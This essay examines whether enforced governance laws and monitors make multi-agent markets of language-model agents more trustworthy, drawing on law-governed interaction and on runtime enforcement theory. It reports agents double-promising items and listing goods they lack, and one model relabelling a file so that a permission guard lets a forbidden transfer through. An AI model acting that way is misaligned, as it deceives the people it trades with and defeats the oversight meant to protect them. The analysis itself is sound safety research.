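# Whether governance laws attached to autonomous agents can increase trust in multi-agent systems

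## Autonomous agents, governance laws and the meaning of trust

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for someone without asking for approval of each step. Today such agents often run on a language model. Agents from different makers that interact, and can join or leave freely, form an open multi-agent system. The people who use such a system cannot inspect all of its members, and usually neither can the company that runs it. One proposed remedy is the governance law, an explicit, machine-readable rule about what agents may, must or must not do towards each other or the outside world. Something outside the agent enforces it. Such laws are meant to let people depend on the system without knowing which agents are in it.

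When a person sends an agent to buy a used tablet online, the sellers may also be agents, whose owners and makers the buyer doesn't know. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a market, in which 100 agents listed goods from a public eBay sample, haggled and confirmed deals. The agents were instructed to list only what they owned and to describe its condition truthfully. In one run, a seller agent using GPT-5.5 promised its only tablet to two buyers, though nobody had told it to cheat. Over seven simulated days of ordinary instructions, agents on all five tested models tried to promise one item to several buyers, with 71 attempts in total. Agents also tried 34 times to list goods they did not own.

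Instructions of that kind are written rules that the agent reads but nothing enforces. A governance law needs an enforcer, a component that checks actions against the law and acts on the result. (Papers also call it a controller, mediator, monitor or guardrail.) An enforcer can use prevention, blocking or changing a forbidden action before it takes effect, so that the false listing never appears. Or it can let the listing appear and impose a penalty afterwards, such as a fine or a suspension. The older literature calls prevention "regimentation" and penalties "sanctions".

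How much either achieves depends on coverage, the share of harmful actions that the law forbids and the enforcer can see. In Wang and colleagues' first three markets, which each ran for 30 days, the platform blocked any listing whose title failed a check against the seller's inventory. Agents tried 318 times to list goods they did not hold, and 292 of those listings reached the market anyway. The check did not cover double promises, because the platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. Coverage is also limited by checkability, which is whether an inspection can tell a violation from compliance. A stock record can settle whether a seller holds a tablet, but it is harder to check whether the tablet's condition is "good", and the buyer of a shipped item in this market could not inspect it before confirming.

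When a law is attached to an agent from outside, the enforcer stands between the agent and everyone else and doesn't need to know how the agent works. Minsky and Ungureanu (2000), in *Law-Governed Interaction*, treat agents simply as sources and targets of messages. This suits a market of strangers, where the developer of a selling agent has no reason to show anyone the code. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, use commerce to explain a limit of this approach. Software can prevent actions that happen inside software, such as overdrawing a bank account, but it cannot make a seller take a parcel to the post office. The only option then is a penalty, which has to reach the person or firm behind the agent. Otherwise, as Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004) point out in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, an agent can sell poor goods, leave with the money and come back under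 a new identity.

### Who trusts whom

Three kinds of trust are involved when a buyer sends an agent to purchase a tablet in a multi-agent market. As a user, the buyer has to trust the system enough to let an agent spend her money there. As the operator, the company that runs the market has to trust the system enough to let strangers' agents trade unattended. The agents also have to trust each other, since the buyer's agent must decide whether to confirm the deal before the tablet arrives. A law that supports one kind of trust may not support another. For example, a spending cap protects the buyer but does nothing about the company's problem with fraudulent sellers. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that write code, where trust depends on who is relying on the agent, under what conditions, and how serious a failure would be.

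These differences can be missed because "trust" is used in more than one sense. Ramchurn and colleagues define trust between agents as a belief that the other party will keep its word, or return a favour, even when it could gain more by defecting. They also use "system-level trust" to mean that the rules of encounter force participants to be trustworthy. An enforced law increases trust in this second sense by definition, whether or not any buyer, company or agent has become more willing to depend on anyone.

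### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) distinguishes trust, a psychological state of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. A system is trustworthy to the extent that it does what those who depend on it need, whatever they believe about it. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with trustworthiness.

The idea that trust should match a system's abilities comes from research on autopilots and industrial controls. Lee and See (2004) reviewed this research in *Trust in automation* and advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. These are cases of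 overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do. Distrust is the opposite error, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

A buyer who delegates to an agent gains *g* from a sound deal and loses *l* on a bad one. If a deal is sound with probability *p*, delegating pays when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*, that is, when *p* > *l*/(*g* + *l*). If she stands to gain $10 or lose $40, at least 80% of deals must be sound. In BazaarBench, under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals went through even though the item was unavailable or its condition was overstated. If all the others were sound, delegating would earn her about $2.30 a deal. When Wang and colleagues instructed the tested agents to exploit other traders, the bad share rose to 33.4%, and the same delegation would lose her $6.70 a deal. The platform's completion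 rate, which a market might advertise, fell only from 86% to 83%, so a buyer who judged by it would go on delegating. A law would help buyers if it lowered the bad share, or if it showed those who were staying away that the share was already low. An announcement that raised a buyer's confidence without lowering the bad share would cost her money.

People do not reliably notice when a weaker agent represents them, even with their own belongings at stake. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees without going back to them for approval. In two parallel test markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about a fifth of the $12 median price. Yet participants rated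 the fairness of the deals almost identically on a seven-point scale, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. When they ranked whole bundles, 17 of the 28 people who had one market with each model preferred the Opus result. The participants were volunteers at one AI company, and perceived fairness is related to trust but is not a direct measure of it.

Lee and See give some reason to think that a law could help people judge agents better. People base trust on a system's past performance, the process by which it works and the purpose behind it, and a readable law provides information about process that the agents themselves do not. People similarly trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. However, Lee and See also cite work on organisations in which enforcing procedures may fail to build trust when people are mainly worried about values or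 motives. For example, a rule about duplicate listings will do little to reassure a buyer who suspects that the market favours its own sellers.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibrating trust presupposes a known and stable benchmark of trustworthiness. Many decisions have no such benchmark because the goals are unclear or shift as the person uses the tool. The objection applies to questions like "was this the right tablet for me?" but has much less force against questions like "did the seller own it?", which are the kind governance laws mostly address. It still exposes a temptation to measure trust in the rule and report it as trust in the outcome. Where a benchmark exists, *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal AI, reduces appropriate reliance to two rates: how often people accept correct output, and how often they catch incorrect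 output. A law that makes users accept everything raises the first rate but lowers the second to zero.

### Trust, or only reliance?

Some writers hold that people trust other people but only rely on software, so "trust" is the wrong word for relations with autonomous agents. *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?* (Durante, 2010) rejects this view but sets out the reasons for it. Trust seems to involve judging motives, and it brings with it betrayal, blame and repentance, which do not obviously apply to a program. People also want programs to be predictable, and a fully predictable agent leaves no room for trust. Durante quotes Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, who would like artificial agents to be "boringly predictable".

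Durante replies that full predictability is out of reach in a multi-agent system, because each agent keeps adapting to an environment made up largely of other agents. Anyone who depends on such a system controls only part of the situation, and for Durante, trust connects that part with the rest, whether the other party is human or artificial. A program looks like a rule-follower to someone who can read its code, but like an agent that could have acted otherwise to a user who cannot. Artificial agents lack emotions, but a third party's public record of their failures can stand in for repentance, and a sanction can work without fear if it lowers the agent's chances of acting again.

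This argument is convincing about the buyer's position, which is much the same whether a person or a program is behind the listing. It is less convincing about the program, because it does not show that software can betray anyone. Governance laws do not depend on software having that capacity, so trust here means a person's or agent's willingness to depend on a system whose behaviour they cannot fully check. This definition leaves out motives and is close to that of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Lee and See call theirs the most widely used definition, but themselves use "trust" only for the attitude behind the willingness. They call the act of depending "reliance", and people can rely on something they do not trust because they lack time or an alternative.

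Durante also raises a difficulty for the view that enforcement creates trust. A concert producer who wants a band to appear can sign a contract that promises compensation. If she fears the band will be in no state to play, she can use a recording. She has to trust them only when the point is to show that they are great live performers. On this account, prevention replaces trust between the parties with trust in the device. So a law might reduce the need for the buyer's agent to trust any seller while making the buyer more willing to use the market. Whether that counts as more trust depends on whether one measures the agent's trust in sellers or the buyer's trust in the market.

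### From social laws to language-model agents

The idea is over thirty years old. *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1992) began a line of work on "social laws", which restrict what each agent may do so that all of them can pursue their goals without interfering with each other. Their fuller treatment, *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), has designers set the laws in advance and uses mobile robots as its example. Designing useful laws turned out to be hard. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that the theory assumed agents would obey, even though obeying some laws may be irrational when each agent has a different designer.

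Law-governed interaction, Minsky and Ungureanu's scheme, put a controller beside every agent. Research on electronic institutions and normative multi-agent systems then widened the notion of a law. Noriega and colleagues describe rules that define what an action counts as, alongside rules that permit or forbid it. For example, handing over a tablet counts as a sale only if the seller owns it. They also argue that a rule agents cannot break resembles a law of physics more than a norm. Much of this research has concerned rules that agents can break and what happens when they do.

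*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) found that industry had hardly begun to adopt the field's tools, and that its communication standards had received little attention for years. Language models revived the question of governance by producing agents that can negotiate in plain English for anyone. They also changed how agents receive norms. Many earlier agents ran on explicit beliefs, goals and plans, which a designer could write to take account of a norm. A language-model agent receives the norm as text, and BazaarBench shows that it can still fall far short of complying. Anthropic concluded from Project Deal that policy and legal frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist.

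### What different kinds of evidence can show

The question of whether governance laws increase trust has two parts: whether enforcement makes a system more reliable, and whether it makes people or agents more willing to depend on it. A formal proof can help answer the first by showing that a forbidden action never takes effect, whichever agent attempts it, provided that the enforcer sees every action and works as specified. Even then, the law may not forbid the right things. Engineering tests measure how a real enforcer performs instead of relying on these assumptions. They count the violations it stops and the legitimate actions it stops by mistake, but only for the attacks and tasks that the testers thought of.

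Experiments with groups of agents can change one law, keep the rest of the market fixed and attribute the difference in outcomes to that law. They can also record whether agents start to pay in advance or deal with strangers, which is evidence about reliance between agents but not about people. The markets in these experiments often have little variety in models. Every agent in Project Deal was a Claude model, and each of BazaarBench's 30-day markets ran on a single model. Reports from systems in use cover more varied agents and real money, but they seldom include a comparison with the same system without any laws.

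Only experiments on people can show that a law causes users or operators to trust a system more. They can also show whether that trust matches the system's reliability, if the experimenter varies both the reliability and what people are told about the system. If only the description varies, the experimenter cannot tell whether people understand the system better or were merely persuaded by the description. Surveys reach larger and more varied groups and record what people say they would want before handing over a task, but not what they would do or whether their confidence would be justified. When surveyed, for example, participants in Project Deal rated the weaker agent's deals just as fair as the stronger one's.

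## The argument that enforced laws let strangers rely on each other

Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws depended on designers who would build obedience into every agent. Minsky and Ungureanu began from systems where nobody can arrange that, because separate organisations build the parts "with little, if any, knowledge of each other". Birds in a flock hold formation because they are born with the same rules, and a programmer can give the same rules to every process in one program. Agents from strangers have no such common origin. For them, the argument runs as follows:

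1. Members of an open group have little reason to trust each other to follow a rule unless something compels them all to follow it.
2. One explicit law can state the rule for every member.
3. A trusted enforcer can apply that law to every message the members exchange under it, whatever their code looks like.
4. Each member can therefore count on the others to keep to the law without knowing who built them or how they work.

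Enforced laws let strangers rely on each other only for the behavior those laws cover. Minsky and Ungureanu write in *Trust Management Under Law-Governed Interaction* that an agent under a law "can be trusted implicitly to satisfy the policy defined by this law". If the law forbids promising one tablet to two buyers, a buyer can count on any seller under that law to promise it only once, but she can't infer from this whether the screen is scratched.

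*Regularity-Based Trust in Cyberspace* (Minsky, 2003) distinguishes trust based on regularity from trust based on familiarity. Trust based on familiarity comes from knowing a particular party, through one's own dealings or other people's reports. Trust based on regularity comes from knowing that all members of some class behave in a certain way. For example, a driver who enters a junction on green usually knows nothing about the drivers waiting on the side road, but she relies on them to stay there because she knows that drivers stop at red lights.

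The distinction helps explain why laws might matter most in open systems. An agent that has just arrived, or has come back under a new name, has no history for others to consult, but a regularity covers it from its first message. On the road, habit and policing maintain the regularity. Programs from strangers share no habits, so an enforcer has to create one.

### How law-governed interaction works

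Minsky and Ungureanu implemented their scheme, law-governed interaction (LGI), in a toolkit called Moses. A group under LGI has a law, a set of agents, the messages they can exchange under the law, and a control state for each agent. The control state records the information about its agent that the law depends on, such as the agent's role or remaining budget. The agent's controller keeps this record, and the agent cannot access it directly.

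To join a group, an agent first obtains a controller, which has no particular law loaded yet. The agent then applies to the group's secretary, a program that holds the law and the list of members. The secretary loads the law and a starting control state into the controller, and is not involved in the messages that follow.

The law applies to regulated events, chiefly the sending and arrival of messages. When an event *e* occurs at agent *x*, the controller computes a ruling

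*R* = *L*(*e*, *CS*ₓ),

where *L* is the law and *CS*ₓ is the control state of *x* at that moment. The ruling is a list of operations for the controller to carry out, for instance to change the control state or pass the message on. If the list is empty, the message has no effect. Since *R* depends only on *e* and *CS*ₓ, the controller does not have to ask a central authority or another agent what to do. And since every controller in the group carries the same law, the local decisions add up to a rule for the whole group.

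A message normally passes through the sender's controller and then the receiver's. The sender's controller attaches a hash, a short code computed from the text of the law, and the receiver's controller accepts the message only if the code matches the hash of its own law. If the controllers work correctly, an agent cannot forge a message under the law or deal with others under a laxer version of it.

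The running example in the 2000 paper is a database with many clients. To stop some clients from crowding out the rest, the law charges one unit of budget for each query. An agent with the role of regulator hands out the units, and clients may pass them on to each other. All budgets start at zero. Suppose the regulator gives two units to client A, and A later gives one to client B:

| Event | What the controllers do | A's budget | B's budget |
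|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator sends A two units | The regulator's controller confirms its role and forwards the message; A's controller adds 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A sends a query | A's controller finds a positive budget, subtracts 1 and forwards the query | 1 | 0 |
| A gives B one unit | A's controller finds that A has a unit to give, subtracts it and forwards a credit; B's controller adds 1 | 0 | 1 |
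| A sends another query | A's controller finds a budget of 0 and does nothing | 0 | 1 |
| B sends a query | B's controller subtracts 1 and forwards the query | 0 | 0 |

A's second query disappears without notice to A, because this law has no rule for notifying a client whose budget has run out. The transfer to B shows how local checks protect strangers. B's controller adds a unit without checking A's budget, because the credit arrived under the same law, which lets A's controller send it only after subtracting a unit. If A posed as the regulator and tried to send B a credit of 100, A's controller would find no regulator role in A's control state and would ignore the message. The database therefore receives no more queries than the regulator issued units, regardless of how A and B work internally.

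Even this small law needed two amendments. Clients could hold unused budget while others ran out, so Minsky and Ungureanu added an obligation that makes a client forfeit its budget to the regulator if it makes no query for ten seconds. They note that logics of obligation let people reason about what an agent must do but provide no way to make it happen. Under this law, the agent's controller sends the budget back, so the agent doesn't need to cooperate. The second amendment returns budget units to the sender when a transfer fails, because those units had previously been lost.

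### A central mediator and a richer language

The budget law suits separate controllers because each decision depends on only one client's record. Other rules depend on what several agents have done, such as which stage a joint negotiation has reached. *Enhancing the Environment with a Law-Governed Service for Monitoring and Enforcing Behavior* (Paes, Carvalho and colleagues, 2007) describes M-Law, an enforcer designed for such rules. Its mediators intercept the messages between agents, forward those that comply with the law and block the rest. The laws are written in XMLaw, a language that organises interaction into "scenes", each with its own protocol, norms and clocks.

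They illustrate the language with a supply-chain game from the Trading Agent Competition, in which assemblers buy components from suppliers and may send only a limited number of requests for quotation a day. If the limit is five, the mediator checks that each request has a valid delivery date and that the assembler has sent fewer than five that day. If so, it forwards the request and adds one to the count. It blocks a sixth request, and a clock resets the count to zero the next day. The permission to send requests begins when the negotiation opens and ends once the assembler places an order.

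An LGI controller could enforce this limit too, since it concerns only one agent's messages. The designs differ more when agents share a state. A single mediator monitors the whole negotiation and runs on one clock, which makes global laws easy to write. But it can become a bottleneck, and one overactive agent can slow down everyone else. Paes and colleagues describe M-Law as a pool of mediators that can grow with the number of clients, but the version they built has only one, which they acknowledge limits its scale.

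Keeping many controllers synchronized also adds overhead. A thesis chapter on M-Law, *Infra-estrutura de Implementação*, estimates this overhead for AMELI, a system that gives every agent its own "governor" but runs a shared protocol. Each message that changes the protocol's state has to trigger an update to every governor. If *n* agents exchange *x* such messages, the total is about *x* × *n* updates, so 1,000 messages among 50 agents would require roughly 50,000.

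A mediator can also keep records. *Interaction laws for dependability explicit computing in open multi-agent systems* proposes laws that make mediators collect data on the system's dependability and publish it in a registry, where it can guide decisions while the system runs. Minsky and Ungureanu's argument does not include such a record. A law that silently blocks violations makes a system safer, but a published record could also help users judge how much to trust it.

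### What the two projects measured

Minsky and Ungureanu measured the speed of a Moses controller on a 296 MHz Sun machine. The controller took about 3.5 milliseconds to evaluate an event and processed between 290 and 390 events a second, depending on how many clients it served. Throughput was highest with five clients and less than 10% lower with ten.

Minsky and Ungureanu estimate the delay to a whole message by assuming a faster controller, which takes 1 millisecond per event, and 100 milliseconds for an ordinary message between distant networks. With each controller on its agent's own machine, a message under the law would take about 102 milliseconds, compared with 202 through a central coordinator. But they advise against local controllers where agents might tamper with them. A trusted authority should then run the controllers elsewhere, and the same message would take about 302 milliseconds,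 or 202 if both agents share a controller. The overhead is therefore negligible only for groups that do not expect tampering, which strangers have the least reason to assume.

Paes and colleagues built a prototype of part of SELIC, the system through which Brazil's central bank settles trades in government securities. The prototype had ten agents, representing financial institutions, and one mediator, whereas the real system had 4,900 participants in December 2004. They reported that moving the rules out of the source code made them more transparent and easier to change, but gave no timings or counts of violations.

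Neither project measured whether any person or agent became more willing to deal with strangers. Minsky and Ungureanu write that a common law gives members "the ability to trust each other", but they infer this from the design. The inference is about what members would be justified in expecting, not whether they would come to expect it.

### Where the trust goes

One objection is that the law only relocates trust. The buyer no longer needs to trust the seller's agent, but she does need to trust the controllers and whoever wrote the law. Minsky accepted this. *Survey of Papers from the iTrust 2003 and 2004 Trust Management Conferences* (Klyne, 2004) summarises the 2003 paper's view that trust in regularities depends on "a seed element of familiarity-based trust", which means someone has to know the enforcer before strangers can rely on what it enforces.

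Supporters reply that a controller that enforces laws can be much easier to trust than a crowd of agents. The same controller program can enforce any well-formed law, so one inspection of it serves every group that uses it. Minsky and Ungureanu think people can trust a controller as they trust their email software or browser when malice is not a concern. When malice is a concern, they want an authority to certify the controllers and the machines they run on, and controllers to sign their messages to each other.

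As a hypothetical example, suppose a task depends on 100 strangers, each of whom will independently follow the rule with probability 0.99. The chance that all of them will follow it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they all act through the same enforcer, which is 99% likely to be sound, the chance rises to 99%. But in the remaining 1% of cases, the protection fails for everyone at once. A defect in a generic controller would also affect every other group that uses it.

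It is harder to certify the author of the law. Under LGI, a law can make a controller alter a message in transit or even name a false sender, which Minsky and Ungureanu consider useful in some cases. Their budget law protects clients from each other, but it lets the regulator wipe out any client's budget by sending a negative amount. Moses also cannot guarantee that evaluating a law will ever finish, so the law's designer has to ensure that it does. The matching codes on messages prove that two agents are under the same law, but they are no evidence that the law is fair or free of mistakes.

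An explicit law at least lets people check the rules. A seller who suspects that a market favours its own goods could look for the rule that does so, which is impossible if the rule is hidden in the operator's code. But someone has to be able to read the law, and Moses laws are Prolog programs. The thesis chapter on M-Law reports that, without a supporting tool, XML laws were error-prone to write and hard to read, which led to a new syntax. In the supply-chain example, the XML names a Java class that checks the number of requests, so anyone who wants to know the actual limit has to look beyond the XML. Most users would have to rely on an expert to read the law for them, which again moves part of the trust, this time to the expert.

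### Who is bound, and to what

In Minsky and Ungureanu's proposal, joining a group is voluntary. Enforcement only ensures that messages sent under the law conform to it, and agents may communicate in other ways. But Minsky and Ungureanu argue that a service can require its users to operate under the law. If the database accepts only queries sent under the budget law, every client must keep to a budget.

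This is a good answer when the law controls access to what it protects, such as a database or a market's payment system, but a poor one when agents can do the harm elsewhere. For example, two sellers' agents could agree on prices over another channel and then trade while fully obeying the market's law.

Before LGI, Minsky had designed a way to impose one law on an entire distributed system. It proved impractical for systems on the internet, and LGI replaced it with voluntary groups. Minsky (2014) returned to covering whole systems in *Bracing Heterogeneous Distribted Systems via Built-in Frameworks*, with a framework that controls messages between a system's components and to and from its environment, still without regard to the components' code. This suits a company that runs the whole system better than a market whose members can also interact outside it.

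The 2000 paper is also limited to inadvertent violations, which result from bugs or ignorance of the law. It leaves malicious ones mostly to companion papers on security. A client with a bug may try to overspend its budget, and its controller will stop it. A malicious client may tamper with the controller, pose as someone else or look for permitted messages that add up to a forbidden result. Certification and signatures protect against tampering and impersonation, but not against gaps in the law. Language-model agents fit neither category well. Nobody told the BazaarBench seller to cheat, but it would be risky to assume that such an agent will never find a way around its controller.

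Laws of this kind govern agents' interactions, not their intentions. Minsky and Ungureanu acknowledge that LGI is "not sensitive to the internal behavior of agents". They see a law as a constraint on how agents coordinate, and would reserve it for policies that are critical to the group and that several different agents could break. The agents decide everything else, such as when to transfer budget and to whom.

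For many purposes, an agent's intentions do not matter. The commercial policies tried included refunds under specified circumstances and a ban on duplicating certificates that represent electronic cash. A refund law works even on a seller who would rather keep the money, if the condition for the refund appears in a message. A condition such as a scratched screen appears in a message only if somebody reports it truthfully. Some rules about messages also can't be enforced by a monitor that only watches events as they happen.

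### Safety as institutional design

Recent work on language-model agents restates the argument in terms of institutions. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes an institution as a system that tells agents the rules and keeps track of who may do what. It can also constrain their actions and determine what happens after it blocks one. The same idea underlies an experiment with enforced rules in simulated Cournot markets, where firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Compared with the argument of 2000, this version puts more emphasis on the records that enforcement depends on.

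In Abdullah X's main experiment, a language model plans a task for an organisation, Alpha, that holds a restricted file. A specialist at another organisation, Beta, usually offers a better reward than the options inside Alpha, but the file may not go to Beta without approval or an authorised clean-up of its contents. With no rule in place, the file went to Beta without either in 46 of 384 runs.

Abdullah X compared two enforcers that differed in the record they consulted. One checked the permission currently visible on the file. It let through 22 violations in 384 runs, all of them among the 96 runs in which an ordinary step such as relabelling could make the visible permission more lenient. The other checked the file's original restriction and any legitimate approval since then, and let through none. (Zero in 384 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.)

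One model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of the 22 violations. In a typical run, it recognised that the policy blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file and then sent it to Beta. It had been told which permission the guard would check, but had not been told to look for a loophole. LGI avoids this weakness by letting only the law's rulings change control states. However, a careless law could still let an ordinary message change a record that should stay fixed. Premise 3 therefore has to cover the enforcer's records as well as its code.

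The experiment also appears to challenge premise 1, because models that had a detailed written rule in their instructions did not need enforcement. With that rule alone, they attempted no violations in 384 runs. Under the stricter guard, the models attempted a forbidden action in 51 runs. The guard blocked every attempt, and in 44 of those runs the model went on to finish the task safely.

But the experimenter wrote those instructions, whereas in an open market the buyer's agent cannot tell whether a stranger's agent has received such a rule or how reliably its model obeys one. The wording also mattered a good deal, since a brief prompt about the same boundary allowed 27 violations.

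## What a monitor can enforce and when penalties deter

A controller in Minsky and Ungureanu's scheme evaluates each message using only what has already happened. It has no information about what the agent will do next or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that this makes some rules impossible to enforce, however well the controller works.

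### Rules a monitor can enforce by stopping an agent

Schneider considered monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when its next step would break the rule. Firewalls work this way, as do most of the protections in an operating system. Such a monitor faces three constraints:

- It observes a single run of the program, so each run must pass or fail the rule by itself.
- It doesn't know the future, so it cannot let a forbidden partial run continue in the hope that later steps will put things right.
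- It must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

Rules that fit these constraints are "safety properties", which require that some bad thing never happens. Let Γ be the set of allowed runs. Γ is a safety property if every run σ outside it goes wrong at some definite step *i*, after which no continuation τ can repair it:

if σ ∉ Γ, then for some *i*, σ[1..*i*]τ ∉ Γ for every τ.

"An agent never sends a message after reading a confidential file" is a rule of this kind. The monitor needs only two states, one for before the agent reads the file and one for after. In the second state, it halts the agent if the agent tries to send a message.

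A monitor can never declare the rule "a seller who has been paid eventually delivers" broken, because however long the buyer has waited, the seller could still deliver later. Schneider gives a similar example, in which a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the provider from doing anything else until it has served the customer, but the provider can respond by doing nothing.

A monitor that can only halt agents cannot enforce a deadline such as "deliver within three days", even though the deadline is a safety property, because halting the seller does not stop the clock. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program. Minsky and Ungureanu's ten-second limit on unused budget is enforceable because the controller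 itself returns the budget.

A monitor cannot enforce some rules because they concern more than one run of the agent. For example, a buyer might want her agent to haggle without revealing the most she would pay. Whether the agent's offers reveal her maximum depends on what it would have offered if the maximum had been different, which the monitor never observes. The monitor could enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all offers once the agent knows her maximum, but then the agent could not haggle. Schneider notes that tightening a rule never breaks a safety property, and that the strictest rule forbids everything.

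Even a safety property is enforceable only if the monitor can stop the agent, the agent cannot tamper with the monitor, and every relevant action reaches the monitor. The last condition is hard to meet. A ban on sending messages works only if whoever writes it has identified every way to send one, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in the system. An agent that can run code or edit a public listing can pass on a secret in many ways without using the "send" command.

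### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more if it can change what an agent does. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied monitors that can suppress an agent's actions and insert actions on its behalf. They required the monitor to make every run obey the rule and to leave unchanged any run that already did.

Their examples include the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only halt an agent must either stop its first action, even if the agent was about to perform the audit, or let it continue without one. An editing monitor can hold back each action while the agent continues as if the action had been accepted. If the agent performs the audit, the monitor releases everything in order. If it never does, nothing takes effect. Databases handle transactions the same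 way, making the steps visible only once the whole transaction is complete. A market could likewise hold a buyer's payment until the seller's agent transfers a software licence.

In these cases the monitor holds back everything else until the agent has done what it should, but does not make the agent do it. For this to work, the run must keep returning to a point where everything so far is in order. Ligatti and colleagues call such rules "infinite renewal properties", meaning that an endless run obeys the rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. All safety properties qualify, as do rules about complete transactions.

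A monitor that withholds actions until they satisfy a rule cannot enforce the rule that an agent must eventually close every resource it opens. An agent could open resource 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, and so on forever. It eventually closes each resource, but at least one is always open, so the monitor can never release the actions. The same problem arises with a busy seller who always has an order outstanding.

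As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot in practice hold back an email until it has seen the reply. Negotiation between agents from different makers consists largely of messages that need replies, so holding actions back is more useful for the final payment than for the bargaining before it. A monitor also cannot insert an action that requires a key it lacks, and a software monitor cannot insert the delivery of a parcel.

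A monitor can also look ahead and intervene before a violation becomes unavoidable. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, study enforcement when the monitor can look only a limited distance ahead, and warn that a norm may be enforceable in theory but not in practice. Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, built monitors that learn a statistical model of a system and use it to predict safety violations. A monitor that acts on predictions will sometimes stop an agent that would have complied.

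### What an imperfect monitor can conclude

So far we have assumed that the monitor sees every relevant action. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) drops this assumption. It describes a monitor by the set of runs the monitor treats as possible given its observations. The monitor reports a violation if all of those runs break the norm and compliance if all of them comply. If some break the norm and others comply, it cannot determine whether a violation occurred.

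A monitor is "sound" if every violation it reports is real, "complete" if it reports every violation, and "sufficient" if it is both. A monitor with a narrow view will miss violations, but it can still be sound, provided it never rules out what actually happened. False accusations come from monitors that register things that did not happen, such as a noisy camera, or from enforcers that punish on suspicion.

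Several monitors can together detect every violation even if each one misses some. In an example from Bulling and colleagues, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car on the left must give way if both are waiting, and they must never be on the narrow stretch together. The left car can break these rules in three ways: by entering while the other car waits, at the same moment as the other car, or when the other car is already there. Each case has its own monitor, which misses the other two cases, but the three monitors together cover them all.

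A seller might promise one tablet to two buyers on different sites. Each site records one innocent promise, and only the combined records show the violation. This is a practical difficulty for open systems, because the sites may belong to competitors who do not share records. Even if the sites share their records, Bulling and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of monitors is sufficient is PSPACE-complete, which means that every known method can take time that grows exponentially as the rules get longer.

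Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, take the monitor as given and change the norm to fit it. Suppose the speed limit on a stretch of road is 60 mph, cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, and the camera can only tell whether a car is going faster than 70. The closest norm the camera can enforce forbids driving at 80. Drivers at 70 break the original limit and go unpunished, but no driver is "punished unfairly". Alechina and colleagues show how to construct the weaker version of any norm of a certain form that misses the fewest violations without adding false accusations. The construction can take exponential time, and they prove that no method can avoid this in general if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

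An operator who weakens a law in this way has to decide what to tell people. Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norms are in force so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. However, publishing a limit of 70 encourages everyone to drive at 70. If the operator still advertises 60, buyers and other road users will expect more protection than the camera provides, which is likely to lead to overtrust.

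### When a penalty makes compliance pay

When the enforcer can't prevent a violation, as with the parcel, it can still punish it. A large enough penalty also makes it rational to obey the law, which resolves Tennenholtz's objection that obedience may be irrational.

Suppose an agent gains *G* from a violation, the enforcer detects and punishes it with probability *p*, and the penalty is *S*, which includes anything the enforcer confiscates. A violation is then worth *G* − *pS* on average. If compliance costs nothing, it pays at least as well as the violation when

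*pS* ≥ *G*.

If a seller would gain $10 by promising the same tablet to two buyers and has a 25% chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least $40 to deter the seller. The title check in BazaarBench stopped about 8% of forbidden listings. With a detection rate that low, the penalty would have to be about twelve times the gain.

The enforcer may also punish agents that have done nothing wrong. If it does so with probability *f*, compliance is worth −*fS* instead of zero. Compliance then pays at least as well when −*fS* ≥ *G* − *pS*, or

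(*p* − *f*)*S* ≥ *G*.

At a false accusation rate of 5%, the seller's penalty has to rise from $40 to $50. The table shows how quickly it grows from there, with *G* = $10 and *p* = 0.25 throughout:

| False accusation rate *f* | Smallest penalty that deters | Average cost to a seller who complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 | $0 |
| 0.05 | $50 | $2.50 |
| 0.15 | $100 | $15 |
| 0.20 | $200 | $40 |
| 0.25 | None is large enough | – |

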